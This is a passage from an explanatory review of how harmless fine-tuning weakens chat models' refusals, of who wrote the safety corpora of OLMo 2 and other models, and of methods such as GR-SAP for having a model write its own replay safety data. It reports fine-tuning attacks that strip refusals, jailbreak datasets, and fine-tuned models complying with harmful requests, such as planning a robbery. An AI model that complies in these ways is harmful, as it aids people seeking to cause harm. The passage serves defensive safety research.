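# Safety training data written by the model itself compared with the original alignment corpus

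## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals and why the original data is missed

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, partly by using safety examples, which pair a harmful prompt with a response that declines or answers safely. Further training on new material, such as customer emails or medical questions, often makes a model comply with more harmful requests, even if the new material is harmless. Mixing the developer's safety examples into the new data helps, but few developers publish them, so researchers have tried having the model write its own.

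The *original corpus* means the safety examples a developer trained a model on, whoever wrote them. *Self-written data* means safety examples whose responses, and often prompts, were written by the model about to be fine-tuned. If a different model wrote the responses, the examples are *other-model data*. How well self-written data replaces the original corpus is an open question.

### How fine-tuning makes a refusal and weakens it

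*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in which language models learn. In pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from vast amounts of uncurated text, but it can't yet follow instructions and has no safety guardrails. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on chosen prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model according to people's judgements of its responses.

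Supervised fine-tuning has a compact formula, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's existing weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. The user's message is u, the standing instructions placed before it are s, and the wanted response is a. If the model gives a wanted response a probability of 0.1, that example adds 2.30 to the sum (with natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.69. Training lowers the sum by making the wanted responses more probable. The procedure is the same whether those responses are refusals or recipes, and the formula has no term that preserves the model's other behaviour. Because all of the model's behaviour depends on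 the same weights, a change that helps with recipes can also change how it responds when someone asks for a bomb.

*Safety erosion* is the rise in harmful responses after a model is fine-tuned on new tasks, even harmless ones. It is usually measured by the *harmful-response rate*, the percentage of test prompts whose responses a judge labels harmful. The judge is often a *guard model*, a classifier that labels each pair of prompt and response safe or unsafe. Guard models can disagree considerably. In *GR-SAP*, a study of safety data written by the model itself, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) used two of them to evaluate the same Mistral model. Its harmful-response rate was 37.25% with WildGuard and 23.60% with Llama Guard 3.

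A model that refused every request would score a perfect zero, so careful studies also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) give the example "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. A model that refuses 25 of 500 such questions has an over-refusal rate of 5%.

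Qi and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as harmful. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Deliberate attacks did far more (fine-tuning on ten harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%), but the Alpaca result is a bigger problem for ordinary users, who have no reason to expect it.

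Later work has confirmed the effect on newer and larger models and shown that it depends on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138. General instruction data such as Alpaca caused most of the increase. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although the maths set raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B refused both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the maths problems, but it began to plan the robbery after fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples.

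However, training on maths data can make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on maths problems, its harmful-response rate on one test set, WildJailbreak, rose from 10.50% to 22.88%. They used more than four times as many training examples as Cao and colleagues, and different test prompts, so the two results need not conflict.

Models whose refusals have been weakened by fine-tuning can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They fitted the probes on the models as released and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The separation shrank just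 before the answer begins, where models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of it. *DataShield* (2026), using a different method, also finds that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though they comply more.

A probe shows what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Still, the finding makes repair look easier, because if the model can still distinguish harmful requests, safety examples only have to restore its response to them. Other explanations are compatible with this one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several from earlier work, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response and that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pre-training.

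### Replay, with old examples or imitations

Neural networks had this problem long before chat models. Training on a new task can abruptly ruin performance on an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard countermeasure is *replay*, which mixes earlier training examples, or imitations of them, into the later training. For safety, the *mixing ratio* is the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data, so a ratio of 0.1 means one example in ten.

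Imitations come in when the old examples are out of reach. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, paired a generator, which produces imitation inputs, with a solver, which does the task. When a new task arrives, the old generator makes inputs like those of the past and the old solver answers them. A new solver then trains on these pairs alongside the new data, with the loss

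$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary training on the new data D. The right-hand term penalizes the new solver when its answer to x′, an imitation input from the old generator G, differs from the old solver's answer. The number r sets the balance between the two terms. When r is 0.9, imitations get a tenth of the weight.

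On image-classification tasks, this *generative replay* kept old skills almost intact. Random noise in place of the imitation images did not help, so the inputs have to resemble the old ones. Generative replay did about as well as replaying real old images, but Shin and colleagues paired those real images with the old solver's answers too, never with the original labels. Their experiment therefore supports using imitation inputs but provides little evidence on whether a model's own answers are as good as the ones it first learned from. That question matters a lot for safety data, because the model learns to refuse from the responses.

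A language model can write both the prompts and the responses, and Fang and colleagues used this ability to apply generative replay to safety training. Two quantities help describe how closely the generated data matches the original.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

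Suppose the original corpus answers certain prompts with a refusal 90% of the time and a model refuses them 50% of the time. The divergence of the model from the corpus is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values for better predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If a model assigns every token in a sentence a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and if each probability is one half, it is 2. The same sentence can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another.

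### Why developers keep the data back

Many developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and fine-tune it, but disclose little about its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points out of 100. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 with its full training data.

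Developers have a commercial motive for withholding alignment data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, note that developers usually regard the data that shapes a model's behaviour as a significant competitive asset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that some training data is private or under licence. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, fear of lawsuits is another common explanation for withholding data, though copyright claims seem more likely to concern books and news articles than refusal examples.

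There is also a security argument for keeping safety data secret. Companies do not publish their safety training, so Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained their own Llama-2 models to study it. Fine-tuned models were up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful when the safety data resembled the data of the later fine-tuning task than when it did not. An attacker who could read the safety data could pick fine-tuning data to match, so the researchers recommend keeping the safety data confidential. That may well be sound advice against attackers, but it also prevents honest users from replaying the original data when they fine-tune.

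A company that runs fine-tuning on its own computers can work around this problem by adding its safety examples to each customer's data. It can't do this when people download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves. With the method in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), 0.00% of harmful requests succeeded after harmless fine-tuning when the provider controlled the process. The rate rose to 20.75% when both the provider's added examples and its control over how the model receives prompts were removed.

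### Why public safety data is an uncertain substitute

Adding a public safety dataset to the fine-tuning data often helps, but seldom enough. Qi and colleagues mixed public refusal examples into Alpaca. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its original 5.5%, and using 1,000 brought no further gain (22.1%). Hsiung and colleagues used the same public examples on one of their own models. Its harmful-response rate rose from 3.33% to 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, and reached 21.67% with the safety examples mixed in. Qi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the training method, because supervised examples may not recreate refusals that the model learned partly through RLHF. If they are right, the original corpus might also fall short when replayed as supervised examples.

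Adding public safety data can even make a model produce more harmful responses. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five harmless tasks and found an average harmful-response rate of 6.28% with no safety data. When one training example in ten came from the public dataset BeaverTails, the rate was 31.60%, although they had removed every response labelled unsafe. Another public dataset, Aegis, lowered the rate for three of their four models but raised it for OLMo 2, from 0.95% to 2.53%.

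A likely reason is that a "safe" response isn't always a refusal. BeaverTails is a collection of harmful prompts, and training on a harmless answer that complies with one of them still teaches the model to comply. Pham and colleagues sorted safety examples by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the response refused. Refusals of harmful prompts worked best, and an augmented version of BeaverTails did better when they kept only those examples. The effect also depends on the model being trained. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that extra safety training could make an already robust model less safe.

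### Preserving safety and improving it

Work on safety erosion often conflates keeping the safety a model had before fine-tuning with making the model safer than it was. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) combines both aims in a single research question, whether one can "restore or strengthen" refusals. The results of Fang and colleagues show why the difference matters. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over four test sets. The rates after fine-tuning are also averaged over five tasks.

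| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with no safety data | After, with self-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

Mistral's harmful-response rate is almost 32 points lower with self-written data than without it. About 8 of those points reverse the safety loss from fine-tuning, and the other 24 are an improvement on the released model. Faithfully copying the released model's behaviour could not have produced that improvement, because it responded harmfully to more than a third of the test prompts. More than half of Llama 3's gain is also an improvement on its released version. OLMo 2 started so low that it had little safety to lose or gain.

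Replaying the original corpus can also do more than preserve a model's existing safety. The corpus contains the responses a developer wanted, which the model may never have fully learned, so replaying it can push the rate of harmful responses below its starting level. The model may then also refuse more harmless prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained a Mistral model on supplied refusals and helpful answers during fine-tuning, which cut harmful responses to 51 points below the starting level but raised over-refusal on one set of harmless prompts by 53 points.

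## Who wrote the original safety corpora

Other language models wrote almost all of the refusals that OLMo 2 learned from. OLMo 2 is the only model in the study by Fang and colleagues whose original corpus is public. For some early chat models, by contrast, human writers largely produced the original corpus.

### Writing and labelling are separate jobs

A safety example consists of a prompt, a response and usually a label marking the pair as safe or unsafe. People may produce one of these parts while models produce the others. A dataset advertised as "human-annotated" can therefore contain no human-written responses if people only applied the labels.

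For fine-tuning, who wrote the response matters most, because the model learns to produce the response. The labels only help decide which examples to include. An example therefore counts as human-written only if a person wrote the response. Human-written data is a third category, alongside data written by the model itself and data written by other models.

Whether an example is other-model or self-written depends on the model being trained. A refusal by Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct is self-written data for that model and other-model data for OLMo 2. At least one public dataset, WildGuardMix, contains responses from that Llama model, which is also one of the four models that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned.

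### Inside OLMo 2's safety data

Outsiders can check who wrote the training data for very few models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *OLMo-Detect* that only OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 give complete access to the data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training (which includes supervised fine-tuning).

Testing a model is an unreliable way to find out what was in its training data. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods of telling whether a text was in OLMo 2's training data. The best method ranked a real training text above an outside text only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would be hard to use such methods to establish whether Llama 3 was trained on a public safety dataset, let alone who wrote the rest of its corpus.

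The Allen Institute for AI took OLMo 2's fine-tuning data largely from Tülu 3, its open recipe for turning a pre-trained model into a chat model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the version for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models has 939,104 prompts. Fang and colleagues treated the three parts that deal explicitly with safety as the original corpus. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 examples each and CoCoNot about 11,000, and together they make up roughly 12% of the mixture.

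Models wrote both the requests and the responses in **WildJailbreak**. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plainly harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that look suspicious or touch on sensitive topics. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful requests and answers for the harmless ones.

GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral then rewrote the harmful requests as jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a request so that a model won't refuse it. The researchers paired each of the 82,728 jailbreaks that survived filtering with the refusal GPT-3.5 had given to the plain version, so the dataset has far fewer distinct refusals than harmful prompts. GPT-3.5 also answered a further 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but are harmless.

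The researchers collected WildJailbreak's jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, so people invented many of the tactics, but they did not write the examples. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the dataset's prompts as the product of crowd-sourcing teams, which the dataset's own paper contradicts.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built **WildGuardMix** to train a guard model, not chat models. Fang and colleagues later used this guard model as their judge. The training set has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 are prompt-response pairs and the rest are prompts alone.

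About 13% of the items are prompts from annotator-written datasets or real user chats, and these came without responses. For the model-generated prompts, Rao and colleagues collected responses from eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the first-generation OLMo-7B-Instruct, adding an instruction to either refuse or comply. GPT-4 wrote another 2,334 responses of types that were difficult for an early classifier, such as answers that comply but carry warnings.

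GPT-4 also did most of the labelling. People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 in 95% of cases on whether the response was a refusal, but in only 82% on whether it was harmful. People labelled only the separate test set in full, with three annotators for each of its 1,725 pairs.

A guard model has to see bad responses to learn to recognise them, so WildGuardMix contains many that comply with harmful requests. Training a chat model on the whole dataset would teach it to comply too. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute kept WildGuardMix's prompts but had GPT-4o write new responses, on the grounds that weaker models had written the old ones. There were also too few old responses, since Tülu 3 uses 50,000 examples, about 12,000 more than the prompt-response pairs in WildGuardMix's training set.

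Brahman and colleagues released **CoCoNot** in 2024 to teach models when not to comply. Unsafe requests are one of its five categories. The other four are requests that are incomplete, that have no definite answer, that exceed the model's abilities, or that treat the model as a person with a life of its own. Models, mainly GPT-4, generated both the training requests and the responses. OLMo 2's "safety" corpus includes CoCoNot, so some of its refusals have nothing to do with harm.

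The Allen Institute doesn't seem to have rewritten the safety responses again for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes only other changes to the supervised data, one of which addressed a problem with model-written data. For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the developers removed instructions that mentioned a knowledge cut-off date, which were left over from synthetic data generation. They had noticed that such instructions were associated with problems such as invented cut-off dates and responses that opened with "As an AI language model...".

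OpenAI's models wrote essentially all the responses in OLMo 2's original safety corpus. The WildJailbreak portion may contain either GPT-3.5's refusals or a newer model's replacements, but OLMo 2 wrote neither. The direct test by Fang and colleagues therefore compares self-written data with data from other models, and it provides little evidence about how self-written data would compare with human writing.

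OLMo 2 learned to refuse by imitating these responses, so its own refusals largely reproduce what it learned from GPT models. Fang and colleagues found that its self-written responses resembled the original corpus more closely than three public datasets did. The two sources being compared are therefore not fully independent.

### The finished OLMo 2 has also learned from itself

Fang and colleagues used the version of OLMo 2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, so the categories of authorship are fairly distinct. The finished version, OLMo 2 Instruct, goes through two more stages, one of which mixes those categories.

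That stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The developers gathered responses from a pool of 20 models and from development versions of OLMo 2 itself. GPT-4o rated the responses, and the highest-rated one became the response to prefer and another the one to avoid. Some of OLMo 2 Instruct's training data is therefore close to self-written, although GPT-4o judged it. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in maths, and has little to do with refusals.

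Most of OLMo 2's safety appears to come from the supervised data. On the developers' combined safety score, where higher is better, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 93.3 at the end of training. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 93.8 to 85.9. All four sizes scored highest after supervised fine-tuning, so the GPT-written responses in that data are the right place to look for what OLMo 2 could forget. This may not be true of models whose developers relied more on RLHF for safety.

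### People mostly labelled the public alternatives

The public datasets that researchers use in place of an original corpus are not human-written either. Most of the human work that their makers often stress was labelling.

BeaverTails, from a team at Peking University, is the clearest example. The team had Alpaca-7B respond to harmful prompts, most of which people had written for earlier tests of chatbots. Human annotators then labelled each prompt-response pair against 14 categories of harm. Alpaca is an early instruction-following model with little safety training, which helps explain why a response labelled safe in BeaverTails isn't always a refusal.

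PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same university, contains responses from several Alpaca-type models built on successive versions of Llama. Annotators labelled the responses and compared them in pairs, with help from AI for both tasks. Fang and colleagues kept the safer response for each prompt when they measured how similar this dataset was to OLMo 2's corpus. The safer of two responses can still be unsafe, so a preference dataset needs further checking before anyone uses it to teach refusals.

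Most of the prompts in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 come from earlier collections of human-written prompts, and a version of Mistral-7B wrote many of the responses. People labelled the prompts, and a panel of language models labelled the responses. NVIDIA also added refusals written by Google's Gemma 2.

Mistral was the only model on which Aegis did slightly better than self-written data, and much of Aegis came from a close relative of Mistral. The difference was too small to show that data does better when it resembles the model's own output, since it was under one percentage point and smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

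GPT-3.5 also wrote the public refusals that Qi and colleagues mixed into Alpaca and that Hsiung and colleagues later used. The refusals come from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a 2023 project that reused harmful prompts people had written for Anthropic. The disappointing results with these refusals are therefore also evidence about safety data written by another model.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels or checks |
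|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | GPT-4 and Mixtral, using tactics from real users | GPT-3.5 | Automatic filters |
| WildGuardMix, as published | Mostly models, about 13% from people | Eight models, plus GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a human check of 500 items |
| WildGuardMix, in OLMo 2 | As above | GPT-4o | None described |
| CoCoNot | Mostly models | Chiefly GPT-4 | People checked the test set |
| BeaverTails | Mostly people | Alpaca-7B | People |
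| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mixed | Alpaca-type models | People with AI help |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mostly people | Mistral-7B, some Gemma 2 | People for prompts, models for responses |
| Self-written data of Fang and colleagues | The model being fine-tuned | The same model | WildGuard |

The self-written data in the bottom row isn't entirely independent of other models. Fang and colleagues used WildGuard to find the responses that needed replacing, and WildGuard was trained on labels from GPT-4. How GPT-4 classified harmful responses therefore had some influence on the data, even though GPT-4 wrote none of the text.

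### How developers stopped writing refusals by hand

The idea of a human-written safety corpus comes from the first generation of chat models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and OpenAI's customers. Safety was a secondary aim, as OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data and to give more weight to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

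Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, used a model instead of people to write harmless responses. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. A model then answered them all and revised its answers using a short list of written principles. A model also judged which of two answers was less harmful, which people had done before. For harmlessness, people contributed only the principles and some of the prompts.

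In this method, the model that wrote and revised the answers had already been trained to be helpful. Anthropic used the revised answers to fine-tune a pre-trained model that had not had that training. The two models were versions of one system at different stages of training, so the data was nearly self-written, though it did not come from the exact model being fine-tuned.

Meta went back to human writers for Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators thought up prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour and wrote a safe, helpful response to each. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta found that the model's own safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so it stopped collecting demonstrations and had people compare the model's responses instead.

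Meta also had Llama 2 answer harmful prompts with an added instruction to respond safely, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. Llama 2's original corpus was therefore partly human-written and partly self-written, so a comparison between it and new self-written data would have self-written data on both sides.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was doing safety training for its reasoning models without human-written responses. In its method, called deliberative alignment, a model receives a prompt together with the relevant text of OpenAI's human-written safety policies, reasons about how they apply, and answers. Another model scores the results. OpenAI trains on the best ones with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to recall the policies by itself.

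Open projects have more often used responses written by other companies' models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in its instruction data with responses from GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses in WildJailbreak, so the replacements may well have included safety data. Developers can keep the prompts in such a corpus while replacing the responses several times, so two models trained on "the same" safety dataset may have learned from responses by different authors.

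The Allen Institute has also begun to generate training data with its own older models. OLMo 2 Instruct generated all the synthetic tasks that *Olmo 3* uses to teach its models to handle long documents. This is still other-model data by the strict definition, although it comes from a predecessor by the same developer. If developers do the same for safety data, the difference between other-model and self-written text will become a matter of degree.

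Who wrote the original corpus also affects how far the OLMo 2 result generalizes. OLMo 2's corpus came from outside models, while the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI published generate responses with the developer's own systems. For models trained that way, the original corpus and fresh self-written data would probably be more alike, and any advantage of one over the other might be smaller than it was for OLMo 2.

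### Human-written refusals remain untested

Some public datasets contain safe responses written by people. In ProsocialDialog (2022), crowdworkers wrote constructive replies to problematic statements, many of which GPT-3 had written. LIMA, a 2023 experiment in training on only 1,000 examples, included 13 prompts with some malicious or toxic content, and its researchers wrote responses that partly or fully rejected them. ProsocialDialog's replies tend to steer a conversation towards better behaviour rather than decline a request, and LIMA's 13 examples are too few to support a comparison.

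No published study seems to have compared the safety of the same model after fine-tuning on human-written versus model-written responses to the same harmful prompts. An experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* only resembles this comparison. The researchers trained one model on general data plus WildJailbreak, and another on the same general data plus a mixture of older public safety sets. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the first model and 66.0% against the second.

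The older mixture included HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Models wrote its responses, and people only chose between them. The older and newer data also differed in their prompts and types of example. The researchers suspect that the older sets did badly because the preferred response in a pair is merely better than the alternative, and may not be good enough to imitate. This explanation concerns how responses were selected, so it would apply whoever wrote them.

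Meta's experience with Llama 2 is the closest to direct evidence, and it is weak. Meta judged the model's safe responses to be more detailed than its annotators', but that is a judgment about quality and style. It doesn't establish which responses would better protect a model's refusals during later fine-tuning. Short human refusals might protect them as well or better.

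## How a model is made to write its own safety data

Chat training teaches a model to answer requests, so getting it to write them requires a special technique. In Fang and colleagues' GR-SAP method, the model first writes requests it should refuse, then answers them as if a user had sent them. Filters remove unsuitable requests. A guard model flags unsafe responses, and the model that wrote them rewrites them as refusals.

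### Restating a refusal that never happened

Fang and colleagues falsely tell the model that it has refused a request on some subject, such as terrorism, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. They also write the start of the model's reply, which agrees to help and breaks off just after an opening quotation mark. They remove any marker that would end the reply there, so the model continues the unfinished sentence, most naturally with a harmful request.

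The subject comes from a list of 38. Some entries are broad (violence, hate speech) and others narrow (animal abuse, banned substances). Several overlap, such as economic, financial and white-collar crime. The model writes 512 continuations per subject, or 19,456 in all. It samples at a temperature of 1, picking each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so the same message produces different requests.

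When given human trafficking as a subject, OLMo 2 wrote a request for ways to travel between two places undetected. When given violence, Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel.

Each request then goes back to the same model as a new message, with no mention of a refusal. Sampling for this step uses a temperature of 0.8 and excludes the least likely tokens, so the responses are slightly more typical of the model than unrestricted samples. OLMo 2 refused to help with the undetected journey. Llama 3 agreed to write the murder scene, although it had just produced that request as an example of one it had refused. The method therefore produces some requests that the model refuses easily and others that it doesn't reliably refuse.

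A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, would be a simpler way to set the subject. Fang and colleagues avoided this because some models, including OLMo 2 and Mistral, don't have one, and because changing a system prompt can make a model less capable or less safe.

### Filtering the requests

The first of three filters scores every request by its perplexity under a small separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It discards the 5% with the lowest perplexity, which tend to be trivial, and the 5% with the highest, which tend to be noise. Because these cut-offs are relative, the filter removes about 1,950 of the 19,456 requests however good the batch is. It doesn't directly select text to which the model being fine-tuned assigns high probability, because a separate model computes the scores.

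The second filter removes near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *a* and *b* agree:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

With so many overlapping subjects, some duplication is likely. The cosine similarity between two requests' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two requests have a similarity above 0.85, only the one that comes first in the index stays.

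The third filter removes any request whose similarity to the keyword for its subject is below 0.5. This keeps the data on topic, but it may also remove requests whose purpose is disguised, since these can have little in common with the keyword. Disguised requests are among the more useful ones for safety training.

None of the filters had a measurable effect on safety. Llama 3's average harmful-response rate after fine-tuning was 5.91% with the raw data, 6.24% after the first two filters and 5.99% after all three. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. OLMo 2's rate stayed between 0.54% and 0.57%. Llama 3 became much safer only when the data included revised responses.

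Generating and processing the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre chip for AI. The same data can then be used for any number of fine-tuning tasks. At the usual mixing ratio of 0.1, one fine-tuning run uses about 700 to 1,000 safety examples, so data generated once is more than enough.

### Earlier ways of drawing out training data

GR-SAP builds on a simpler discovery. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request, which they then had it answer. Repeating this with the 8-billion-parameter model produced three million request-and-answer pairs in 206 GPU-hours.

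Very little of this data concerns safety. A guard model flagged under 1% of it as potentially harmful, and most of the flagged pairs involved specialised advice, such as medical or financial questions. The other categories together made up about 0.24% of the data from the 8-billion-parameter model, or roughly 7,000 pairs in three million, including about 30 on violent crime.

*Magpie*'s quality filters could remove even more safety material. One filter uses a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and Xu and colleagues suggest using it to remove poor responses "such as repetitions or refusals". This suits training a helpful assistant, but it would discard the examples needed to preserve refusals. A system prompt can steer the method towards a subject such as maths, but it has the drawbacks that led Fang and colleagues not to use one.

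The empty turn's success is surprising because supervised fine-tuning usually raises only the probability of the responses and doesn't directly train a model to produce the requests. Xu and colleagues suspected that models still retain some memory of the requests.

Barbero and colleagues confirmed this with OLMo 2. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version using only the opening markers, then searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each by embedding similarity. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity score was 0.95 or more. One generated arithmetic question had the same problem and correct answer as its match but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.986 on embedding similarity but only 0.699 on a character-by-character comparison. They estimate that methods that compare characters miss at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted.

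The marker for the user's turn helps modestly. The average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with it and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a text. Examples were more likely to be recovered if they had many variants or resembled material from earlier stages of training, so refusals of unusual requests may be among the hardest to recover.

Barbero and colleagues then filtered the extracted examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 and trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them. On most of the eight benchmarks, the model scored close to one trained on the original data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 60.5% against 61.2%. But on a test of following precise instructions, it scored 50.3% against 66.2%, probably because the samples contained too few examples of such instructions. Safety could suffer in the same way if the samples contained few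 refusals, but none of the eight benchmarks measured refusals.

Giving the model examples to imitate offers more control. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, tested this on models that learned a series of tasks, such as question answering and translation. They showed two examples of an earlier task to the base model, the version from before any of this training, and had it write more. They used the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples. The latest version of the model then replaced the answers with its own, and the researchers used clustering to choose a varied selection to replay.

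The method needs a few examples of each task, but they don't have to come from the original data. New examples of the same tasks worked almost as well, and so did examples without answers. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) extends the approach to general instruction data, which it reconstructs from the model and mixes with data for a new field.

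Huang and colleagues scored models by how much their answers overlapped with reference answers. After learning five tasks in turn, Llama-2-7b averaged 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when replaying a tenth of the real data, and 52.2 when replaying the same amount of synthetic data. It averaged 53.1 when trained on all five tasks at once.

Huang and colleagues also separated the effects of the prompts and the answers. Real prompts worked better with answers rewritten by the model than with their original answers. Synthetic prompts with synthetic answers generally performed between the two. They attribute the advantage to the lower perplexity of the model's own text, which makes it easier to learn alongside new material. This supports the idea that data close to a model's own outputs is better for replay. However, these models had already learned the tasks well, so their answers were mostly worth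 preserving. A model that complies with harmful requests will write some answers that should not be replayed.

| Method | How generation starts | Control over subject | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | A supposed refusal on a named subject | A keyword for each request | Safety data closer to OLMo 2's corpus than public datasets are |
| Xu and colleagues | An empty user's turn | None, unless a system prompt is added | General instructions, under 1% flagged as harmful |
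| Barbero and colleagues | An empty user's turn | None | Close copies of some fine-tuning examples |
| Huang and colleagues | Two examples of a task | Choice of examples | Most of the performance on earlier tasks |

### Measuring similarity to the original corpus

Fang and colleagues used the MAUVE score to compare their data with OLMo 2's original corpus. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed the score to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. It compares two collections as wholes, without matching individual texts.

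To calculate it, one embeds every text, sorts the texts from both collections into a shared set of clusters, and counts what fraction of each collection falls into each cluster. Call these fractions *P* for the original corpus and *Q* for the other dataset. The KL divergence between them would be infinite if one collection had no texts in a cluster where the other had some. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each collection with a blend of the two:

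$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$$

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

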